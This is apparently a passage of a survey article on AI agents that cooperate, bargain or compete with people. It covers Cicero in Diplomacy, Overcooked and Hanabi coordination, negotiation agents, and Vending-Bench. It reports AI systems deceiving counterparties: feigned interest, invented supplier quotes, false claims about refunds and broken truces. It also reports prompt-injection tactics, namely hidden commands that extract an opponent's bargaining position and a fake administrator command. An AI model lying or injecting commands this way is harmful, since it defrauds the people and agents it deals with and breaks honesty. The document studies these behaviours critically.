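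According to Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other humans. In the league games, however, Cicero coordinated less than the human players did. It gave or received an average of 2.6 support orders per game that matched the move they were meant to help, compared with 3.5 for the humans. Conversation did help it coordinate, since the orders it would have chosen at the start of each turn, before any conversation, would have produced 2.1.

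### The case for calling it deceptive

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that the planner kept Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, said Cicero would never intentionally backstab. Park and colleagues examined the game records and found many examples of deception that Bakhtin and colleagues had not reported. When their survey appeared in *Patterns*, Park told Courthouse News that Cicero had become "a master of deception".

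Park and colleagues' most serious example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once the English player was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero did not simply change its mind, because it allied with England only after planning the betrayal with Germany. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

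The survey also includes clearer betrayals. Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and when the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. Both cases are consistent with Cicero making promises that matched its plan at the time and later changing the plan.

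After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. However, Cicero's intents contain only moves on the board, and its planner doesn't represent whether people think it is human. Brown and colleagues report that they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the language model's tendency to invent details about its personal life, which arose because human players often chat about theirs. The girlfriend was probably an invention that the filters missed, closer to a hallucination than to a strategic lie.

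The North Sea case is harder to explain without premeditation. But the argument for premeditation assumes that one plan lasted through all three exchanges, and Cicero made a new plan after each message. Bakhtin and colleagues also say that it considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over a game. It had no component that could plan to win England's trust now and exploit it later. Its plan may have changed twice, the separate machines may have been working from different plans, or a filter may have missed a contradiction.

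These explanations make a deliberate scheme unlikely, but they don't make Cicero honest in the ordinary sense. The English player relied on a promise that no longer held by the end of the conversation, and Cicero benefited. We would not usually call a person honest if they constantly changed plans without telling the people who were counting on them. The final filter may also have favored messages that reassured England over messages that warned it.

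Meta's claim is therefore true in the narrow sense that Cicero's messages usually matched its plan at the time. Park and colleagues are right that its promises were unreliable and that players who trusted them were worse off for it. But their definition of deception requires a systematic pattern, and a handful of examples chosen from 40 games cannot show how often Cicero misled people, or whether it did so more often than its human opponents did.

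### Testing Cicero with informed players

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured this in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew they would face a computer, and they had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. They also recorded their planned orders before negotiations began, so the researchers could see whether conversation changed those plans.

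Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, or 83%. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Cicero also finished with more supply centers on average than people did with each of the seven powers, which is a better sign of its strength than the number of wins. The gap ranged from almost nothing as Italy to 7.9 centers against 1.0 as Austria.

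To find broken promises, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program to translate English messages into orders. If a player committed to an order but didn't submit it, the program counted a broken promise. It counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient followed it and hadn't already planned to.

| Measure | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
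| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that recipients marked as lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per player in each game and humans broke about 1.4, including commitments made to copies of Cicero. Cicero appears about twice as reliable as people in the first row, but it also sent about twice as many messages, averaging 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for humans.

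The detector is also not accurate enough to settle the matter. Only about half of the messages it flagged contained a broken commitment according to experts (a precision of 0.51), and it found 71% of the real cases, of which the sample had only 28. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report whether the detector worked equally well on human and machine writing, and it could not detect lies about alliances, which people often told. There is no sign in the data that Cicero broke its word more than people did, but the data are too rough to show that it was more honest.

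The players' impressions were even less reliable. They marked Cicero's messages as lies twice as often as they did messages from people, but they correctly identified only five lies among the 2,276 messages that humans sent each other. They also became good at recognizing Cicero, so some of the difference may reflect distrust of a machine. Cicero's contradictions may also have looked like lies. In one of Meta's test games, it advised Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move.

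People also lied more to Cicero than to other humans. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2% of their messages to other humans (45 messages). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. This seems reasonable, since Cicero did not plan around long-term relationships.

### How much the conversation matters

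Humans and Cicero both tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages, but humans succeeded with each other about twice as often as Cicero did with them. This conflicts with the picture of Cicero as a skilled manipulator. The persuasion measure had a precision of 0.81, making it more accurate than the one for broken commitments. Players who recognized Cicero may have resisted its suggestions for that reason alone, so the gap could have been smaller in 2022, when nobody knew an AI was playing. Cicero's design may also have limited its success, because it proposes only actions that the recipient is fairly likely to take, and an action the recipient had already planned doesn't count as persuasion.

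Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, similarly attributes Cicero's success to its choice of moves in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), and says that it struggles to be convincing or deceptive.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. The three used either full English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves worked best, but they brought just 0.2 more supply centers than random messages, and the uncertainty range included zero. Playing France instead of Russia brought 2.8 more centers. The content of Cicero's messages therefore made little measurable difference, at least when the other players were also Cicero.

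Complete silence seems to hurt Cicero's performance more. In the original team's simulations, a Cicero that neither sent messages nor considered incoming ones scored 10.5% against six normal copies, below the equal share of 14.3%. Against six agents that simply imitated people, a normal Cicero scored 32% and one that sent no messages scored 13.7%.

The second comparison is weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems. Cicero's score against the imitation agents rose to 50% when it sent about four times as many messages, and removing the intents and filters did not lower the score. Brown and colleagues explain that in human games, many friendly messages tend to go with friendly behavior. The imitation agents had learned this association, so Cicero could win their cooperation by writing a lot. Human players are unlikely to be so easy to exploit, so a test against simulated people could badly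 overstate how persuasive an agent would be with real ones.

### General language models at the board

Cicero needed a planner built for Diplomacy and a language model trained on Diplomacy conversations. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that general language models could play full games without either. The paper's software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, and lets the models exchange messages before submitting orders. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of the fairly small Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, with OpenAI's o3 at the top. They still made many basic mistakes, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid.

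Conversation may have hurt the performance of the best model, o3. It finished only slightly ahead of Kimi K2 when players could exchange messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead was larger and statistically significant without messages. Other players rated their relations with o3 as unusually good, even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues suggest that these good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies, although they did not test this directly.

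In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey had to improve its relations with six hostile powers, all played by the model Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked much more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these methods and changed the relationship ratings more than twice as much. This is evidence about the weaknesses of one small model, and people might respond quite differently.

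Duffy and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o identify promises made by four models and judge whether their next orders kept them. The share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. These figures can't be compared directly with Cicero's 0.76%, because that is a share of all messages, and most messages contained no promise. Repeated judgments of the same messages also agreed only moderately.

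Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues think the models broke the promises that would most limit their freedom. But the models also often got support orders wrong, and a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing.

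## Overcooked and Hanabi: cooperating with people never met in training

Researchers use the kitchen game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi to study *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating well with a partner never met in training. All players in these games share one score, so when an agent and a person fail to work together, conflicting goals are not the cause. In Diplomacy, players compete even while they cooperate, so one of them may have intended the failure.

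Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the research version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The kitchens test different skills. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily get in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

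In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about color or rank. Together they build five stacks, one for each color, for a maximum of 25 points. A team that makes three wrong plays scores zero.

### How a private code fails

Hanabi agents trained by self-play soon give hints meanings unrelated to their literal content. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the first card from the left. This code works well between copies of one agent, but an unfamiliar partner would learn only which cards are blue.

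Suppose you can see whether your partner should play or discard a card, but can only say "red" or "blue". The team scores 1 if your partner does the right thing and 0 otherwise.

| | Partner takes red to mean "play" | Partner takes blue to mean "play" |
|---|---|---|
| You say red for "play" and blue for "discard" | 1 | 0 |
| You say blue for "play" and red for "discard" | 0 | 1 |

Both codes earn a perfect score, and self-play will settle on one of them more or less by chance. If half of all training runs settle on each code, every agent scores 1 with its own copy, but two agents from different runs average 0.5. When their codes differ, they score 0 every time, which is worse than if the partner had ignored the hint and guessed.

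A partner's mistake also hurts the agent, unlike an opponent's mistake in chess. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

### Training against an imitation of people

The 2019 team tried to solve this by giving the agent a human model to practice with. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them in half. They trained an imitation of a human player on one half, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent that scored well alongside it. This agent is a *best response* to the imitation, meaning it does as well as possible given how the imitation plays. They trained a second imitation on the other half to stand in for people in tests.

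Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The best-response agent did much better. With real people it also beat the self-play agents in most kitchens, but by a smaller margin, and the difference was statistically significant in only some kitchens.

The imitations were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the team added a rule that made them take a random action. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared how the two players divided the cooking and deliveries in the original human games with how models of this kind did. The models did not cover the full range of what people did. An agent that does well with such models may therefore still fail with many people, so the studies with human participants matter most here.

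### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced Other-Play, which needs no human data, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). The method uses the fact that some differences in a game are only differences of label. For example, swapping the names of two colors in Hanabi doesn't change the game. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 ways to rearrange the five colors.

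Before each training game, Other-Play randomly renames the colors separately for each player, so one player's red may be the other's green. A code in which red means "play" then fails most of the time, and the players stop using it as they train. Ordinary hints still work, because a hint picks out the same cards and matches them to the same stack whatever the color is called.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but strangers have no way to agree on which, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-Play chooses the tenth lever and scores 0.9 every time, giving up 0.1 points for a choice that a stranger can work out alone.

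In Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with partners from separate training runs, and in preliminary tests they also scored higher with people. But the theory assumes that the partner has reasoned in the same way, and people often coordinate through labels and shared associations, which Other-Play ignores. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to a famous landmark.

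The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be hard to compute. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoid the list by training players at successive levels, each of which learns to respond to the player one level below. They report competitive results, including when paired with a program that plays like a human. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead presents a way to learn approximate symmetries from the game. Agents trained with 11 of these averaged 23.59 points, but each was paired with a version of itself whose policy had been transformed by a randomly chosen symmetry, not with a person.

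### Populations of varied partners

Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, gives the agent many partners instead of one:

1. Train several self-play agents from different random starting points, so that they develop different conventions.
2. Save copies from early, middle and late in training, so that the pool includes beginners as well as experts.
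3. Freeze all of these partners.
4. Train a new agent to score well with partners drawn from the pool.

In Overcooked, this agent scored higher with people than agents trained by self-play or with a model that imitates people, and people preferred it as a partner. This result weakened the case for collecting human data, but the agent still has to cope with how each partner behaves.

Many later methods try to make the pool more varied. For example, MEP rewards partners for acting differently from the rest of the pool, and GAMMA learns a model of many playing styles and generates new partners from it.

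### Human studies in 2025 and 2026

An agent can also try to recognize its partner's style during the game. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, sorted the play of many artificial partners into a few types and trained an agent to respond to each. During a game, the agent predicts the partner's next action under each type and gives more weight to the types that yield accurate predictions. Suppose two types start with equal weight, and the agent gave the partner's actual move a probability of 80% under the first type and 20% under the second. In the simplest version, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The agent then moves both slightly back towards equality, for instance to 0.77 and 0.23, so that it can still change its estimate if the partner changes strategy.

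The team compared this agent with GAMMA and an agent trained against a fixed population. In the test, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds with AI partners in one of three kitchens. The new agent achieved significantly higher team scores than both other agents. People also rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the population-trained agent.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a pool of self-play agents for billions of steps in randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that pool as its partners in the same range of kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later, which depends partly on what the partner does.

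In their study, 73 people played one game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The other agents included Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and an agent trained by self-play across many kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen and most of the others had. People rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

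Zhang and colleagues could read an estimate of partners' skill from this agent's internal state, even though nobody had given it labels for skill. The people it treated as most skilled also reported the most experience with Overcooked, although the match was loose. With a well-trained artificial partner, the agent put its onion in a nearby pot that would still need another. With a weaker one, it more often walked to a pot that needed only one more onion and started the soup itself.

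In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) produce varied partners in a single kitchen. They choose a situation that came up in training, such as a cook standing in a particular spot, and penalize the practice partners for coming close to it. The partners must then find another way to make soup. As training goes on, the method blocks fewer situations essential to the task, such as picking up a plate. The main agent never learns which situation is off limits. It trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself, and receives only the normal reward.

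The table gives average scores for pairs from the same training run and pairs from different runs.

| Training method | Counter Circuit: same run / different runs | Coordination Ring: same run / different runs | Forced Coordination: same run / different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 200 / 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 128 / 140 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 193 / 160 |

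In Counter Circuit, the agent's score with partners from other runs fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners, so most of the benefit there depends on them.

Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play 35 one-minute games each, covering seven training methods and five kitchens. State blocking had the highest score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. Its teams averaged 2.9 deliveries per game, compared with 2.6 for the next-best method and 1.2 for self-play.

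Neither 2026 study tested the other's new agent, so they don't establish which agent is better. Kang and colleagues also tuned their method separately for each kitchen, while Zhang and colleagues addressed the harder problem of playing in a kitchen the agent has never seen. Both studies show that agents have clearly improved since 2019 at playing with strangers, without training on any human games.

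### Rewarding an agent for steering its team

An agent that adapts to its partner may settle into a poor way of working together. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) therefore reward their agent for moving the whole team towards a better one.

They first train a pool of five artificial teams. Besides the normal score, each agent earns a bonus for making a teammate more likely to take an important action within four steps. The important action is the one expected to change the shared situation most. One network predicts the chance that the teammate will take it, and another makes the same prediction given the agent's latest action. The bonus is based on the increase from the first prediction to the second. If putting an onion on the counter raises the predicted chance from 30% to 35%, the agent earns 0.05 before scaling. It earns no bonus for lowering the chance.

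A third network then learns to recognize which of the five teams the last 20 steps of play resemble. Each team m has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, based on how well it performed, so the current play has an estimated quality of

Q = Σ p(m) × S(m)

where p(m) is the probability that the play belongs to team m. The final agent trains with partners from the pool and earns the normal reward plus

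0.5 × max(Q ten steps later − Q now, 0)

Suppose two teams have quality scores of 0.4 and 0.9. If there is an 80% probability that the play resembles the weaker team's and a 20% probability that it resembles the stronger team's, Q is 0.50. If the two are equally likely ten steps later, Q is 0.65, and the agent earns a bonus of 0.075. A fall in Q isn't penalized, so in principle an agent could let the play get worse and then collect the bonus for improving it again. Sheng and Paleja keep the bonus small so that the agent doesn't pursue it at the expense of the task.

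The agent can't speak, so it influences a person by changing what is in front of them, for example by leaving an onion within reach or taking one job to leave another open. It no longer receives the bonus when it plays with people, but it keeps the habits it learned and still tracks the pattern of play.

Sheng and Paleja tested the steering agent with 30 people. Ten played alone with the agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs with the agent as a third cook. Everyone also played with MEP and GAMMA, in three kitchens, without talking. In the Pipeline kitchen, where ingredients must pass through a longer chain of steps, single players averaged 251.4 points with the steering agent, 217.0 with MEP and 173.7 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination, pairs averaged 479.1 with the steering agent, 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA. These differences were statistically significant. They report no significant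 advantage in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size.

The participants knew the rules and the goal, but the researchers told them nothing about how the agents had learned to play, so they didn't know that one agent had been rewarded for steering. In the questionnaire, the researchers asked about fluency, trust, satisfaction and the division of work, but not about whether players felt steered.

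It is also unclear how much the agent steered people. The quality estimate covers the whole team's play, so the agent can raise it by changing only its own behavior. The human study didn't test the agent without the steering bonus or measure how much the agent changed people's behavior. The higher scores show that the complete system helped in some kitchens, but not that it did so by steering people.

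### What a shared score changes

Players who share a score have little reason to deceive each other. In Diplomacy an agent can gain from a neighbor's wasted turn, but in Overcooked a cook who walks to the wrong pot delays both players. An agent could still have a reason to deceive a person who is about to make a mistake, if a false impression would prevent the mistake and so raise the score. Overcooked gives it few chances to do this because both players can see the whole kitchen.

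Steering is harder to judge. If manipulation means hidden influence, an undisclosed steering agent comes close to it, even though it is rewarded for delivering the same soups as its human partner. But human cooks also leave things where a colleague will use them, and few people would object. The difference may be that people can want things besides a high score, such as trying their own plan or learning to run the kitchen, and an agent rewarded only for points has no incentive to leave room for them.

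The available ratings don't settle this. Fewer collisions and less frustration are good signs, but an agent could produce both by smoothly steering people away from their own plans. In the Diplomacy study with informed players, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded people's plans before they negotiated. A similar record in Overcooked would show how often people dropped their plans, and asking them afterwards would show whether they minded. None of these Overcooked studies reports such a measurement.

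They also don't measure overreliance. An agent that starts the soup when its partner is weak may raise the score while giving a beginner less practice. Testing for overreliance would require people to play afterwards without the agent, or with one that begins to make mistakes. Trust ratings can't replace this test, because high trust in an unreliable agent is part of the problem. In the three-cook games, people still trusted their human teammates more than any of the agents.

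Sheng and Paleja warn that an agent like theirs could disrupt coordination between the humans on a team, or favor efficient patterns that some members don't want. They recommend testing against people's preferences before any real use. Interest in steering teammates is likely to grow anyway. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) name influencing teammates towards better strategies as a possible next step in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, a shorter paper on their style-recognizing agent.

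## Negotiation agents that bargain for a buyer or seller

A buyer and a seller have partly conflicting interests, unlike two cooks in Overcooked, who share one score. Both gain from a deal, but each extra dollar on the price goes from the buyer to the seller. An agent that bargains for one side can therefore raise its score by misleading the other. Agents that learned to negotiate in English were already doing something like this in 2017.

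### Splitting books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, gave two players a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls to divide. Each player saw only their own values for the items, which added up to 10 points for the whole pool. The values differed, and the two players could never both score 10. They exchanged messages until one declared a deal, and then each entered the agreed split separately. If the entries didn't match, or the players gave up without a deal, both players scored zero.

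The team collected 5,808 of these conversations from paid online workers and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the team tried two ways to improve it.

The first was reinforcement learning against a copy of the network. When both copies learned, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers froze the partner and added one round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning, which serves roughly the same purpose as the anchor policy in Diplodocus.

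The second was planning. Before each message, the agent wrote ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. The imitation network could simulate the human in these conversations because it had learned to predict both players' words.

The table shows results against people, who believed they were talking to other people.

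| Agent | Average score (agent / human) | Score when they made a deal (agent / human) | Conversations with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.2 / 7.6 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 / 5.0 | 6.4 / 7.5 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 5.2 / 5.4 | 7.1 / 7.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 / 4.2 | 8.0 / 7.1 | 57.2% |

The agent that used both methods got better deals than its human partners, but over 40% of its conversations with them ended without a deal. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often took zero points rather than give in. The agent had become stubborn because it was trained and made its plans against the imitation network, which gave in much more readily than people did. Against that network, it made a deal 94.4% of the time. Overall, it scored about the same against people as the agent that only imitated them, but its human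 partners scored 1.6 points lower than that agent's partners did.

### Why feigned interest pays

Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which an agent asked for an item that was worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as if it were compromising.

| | Each book | Each hat | The ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to the human | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent first offered the ball in return for everything else, which would have given the human 2 points. The human refused. The agent then asked for only the hats, and the human accepted. The human got the books and the ball, worth 4 × 1 + 2 = 6 points, and the agent scored 10.

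Giving up the books didn't lower the agent's score, but the human saw a concession that tripled their own. A human who knew the agent's values could have held out for one hat as well. That split would have given the human 8 points and the agent 5, which the agent would still have preferred to no deal. So the feint may have kept the agent from losing as many as 5 points.

The agent asked for something it didn't need but made no false statement. Its request still fits the definition of deception by its effects if such messages scored well because they created false beliefs about the books. Lewis and colleagues note that the imitation network would give a deceptive message a low probability, because the workers were generally honest, but the planner could still choose it for its expected score. They don't report how often the imitation-only agent feigned interest, so we can't tell how much the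 pursuit of points increased this behavior. The human in this example complained that the ball was worth nothing to them, though it was worth 2 points.

### What a bargaining agent has to guess

In a sale, each side has a *reservation price*, the worst price it would still accept. Suppose a seller would take $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over how to split the $30 difference. An agent for the buyer would benefit from knowing the $40 figure, because it could then offer $41. It would also benefit from lowering that figure. A seller who hears that nobody buys this kind of bicycle any more might settle for $30, whether or not the claim is true.

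Patience works the same way. In a standard economic model, two sides take turns making offers, and the gain from a deal shrinks with every round of delay. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the shares of its value that the first and second side keep after one round, the side that makes the first offer gets

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the total. If both keep 90%, the first side gets 53% of the $30, or $15.79. If the second side keeps only 80%, perhaps because it needs the money soon, the first side gets 71%, or $21.43. The model assumes that each side knows how patient the other is. In practice they have to guess, so an agent can gain by hiding its own deadline or by making the other side feel rushed.

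Software can also bargain more patiently than people. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites 2022 work by Green and Plunkett, who trained agents on past eBay negotiations. The agents outperformed human buyers by opening with more extreme offers and bargaining for longer.

Finally, the agent has to guess what the other side believes about the agent's limit. If the seller thinks the buyer will stop at $50, the price will probably end up below that, and if the seller learns that the buyer's limit is $70, it may end up close to $70. A model of humans would predict all three, and an agent gains from moving any of them in its favor. A reward based on price doesn't distinguish between finding out the other side's limit and shifting it.

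### Agents that bargain with other agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times, over a chair, a rental contract or a job offer. They all ran on the small language model GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions rather than models.

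Agents with warmer instructions made more deals but got less out of each one, while more dominant agents got more out of the deals they made. The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. It then answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?", a question from a popular negotiation book. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of all agents. The overall winner planned at length before each negotiation, guarded its plan against attacks like these hidden commands, and reached a deal 81% of the time.

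Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how model strength affects bargaining over real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them, each with a $100 budget. Nobody could intervene once trading began. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The company ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The median price was $12. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku.

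Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 as the even point, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. One would expect more people to prefer Opus, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. A larger study might find that people do notice a little. Still, these participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered. Ordinary customers never see what a better agent would have got them, so they may be even less likely to notice.

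Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Project Deal, but dominance did make one in the competition. The competition was far larger and could detect smaller effects, so the two results may not conflict. Neither study counted how often the agents misstated facts.

### What shop-running agents wrote to suppliers, customers and rivals

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has looked for misstatements directly. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final account balance. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark lists adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands among the difficulties. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

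Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) uses a fairly strict test for lying, because models often misremember prices. A false statement counts as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. All three models lied to suppliers by this test.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier for $1.00. When the supplier refused, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier in writing that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, presented the results as its previous distributor's prices, and said a three-week relationship had lasted months.

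Customers also fared badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three earlier Claude models lied about paying refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 in total across six Arena games. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

Lies to rivals often took the form of broken truces. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes an Arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate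 the competitor's prices, a tactic aimed at the competitor's alternatives rather than its beliefs.

A model doesn't need to lie to do well on this test. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, had the highest average balance at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol lied and made $14,428, and Opus 5.5 lied and made $9,235. But these models differ in many other ways, so the ranking can't show whether lying helps a given model. The soda example suggests it sometimes does, since the false quote was followed by a price 26% below what Opus 5.5 had been paying.

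It is less clear how far this behavior would carry over to a real shop. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work for Anthropic, says the Arena instructions threatened to shut down agents that earned too little. Few shop owners would write such instructions. Models may also recognize the simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper describing the test and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It also haggled weakly. A model might treat real suppliers better or worse than ones it believes are simulated.

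### Bluffing and fraud

One could argue that people always bluff when they bargain, and that no experienced seller believes a buyer who calls $50 their final offer. American law largely accepts such bluffing. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under an official comment, claims about what a party would accept ordinarily don't count as such. A buyer also has no general duty to reveal their limit, though sellers may have to disclose some hidden defects.

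Roughly, a person commits fraud by knowingly making a false statement about an important fact to get someone to rely on it, if that person reasonably does and suffers a loss as a result. Inventing an offer from a third party can qualify. In 1952, in *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation*, the highest court of Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had allegedly made up a higher outside offer. A promise can also be fraudulent if the person making it never intends to keep it. The details vary between courts and countries, but the law generally distinguishes statements about one's own bargaining position from statements about facts in the world.

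By this standard, the feint with the books and the human's remark about the ball are ordinary bargaining, but the $1.00 soda quote is not. If a human buyer had sent that quote to a real supplier, the supplier might well have had a legal claim. Andon Labs similarly distinguishes asking for a low price, which it considers normal, from citing a price history that doesn't exist.

The moral case for bluffing also depends on both sides knowing what they are taking part in. The workers in the 2017 study thought they were bargaining with another person, but they were bargaining with a program that tested ten messages before each reply. If both sides use agents and know it, bluffs about limits seem hard to object to. That wouldn't excuse false quotes, and it wouldn't help people who lose money without noticing because their agents are weaker.

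Most American states have long had laws that recognize deals made by "electronic agents", so Anthropic's claim that legal frameworks for agents that trade on our behalf don't exist yet is too strong for contracts. It is less clear who is responsible for an agent's fraud, because fraud usually requires that someone knew a statement was false, and an owner who only told an agent to make money may never have read its emails.

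An instruction to make money doesn't help an agent distinguish bluffing from fraud, since both can lower the price. Developers have to teach that distinction separately, and an agent that learns to follow one rule may still break another. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion with its rivals about thirty times but kept giving its suppliers invented quotes.

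## Recommender systems that can change what users want

A recommender system chooses posts, videos or products for the same people many times a day, sometimes for years, whereas a bargaining agent usually deals with someone once. The recommender can therefore affect what people later want from it. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person likes or wants that is caused by the system serving them. Some shifts make a person easier to satisfy, and a system rewarded for long-run engagement can get more reward by causing them. In simulations, recommenders have learned to do this. Experiments on real platforms show that feeds can change opinions, but they haven't shown that any deployed system learned to change opinions because doing so increased its reward.

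### One click or many

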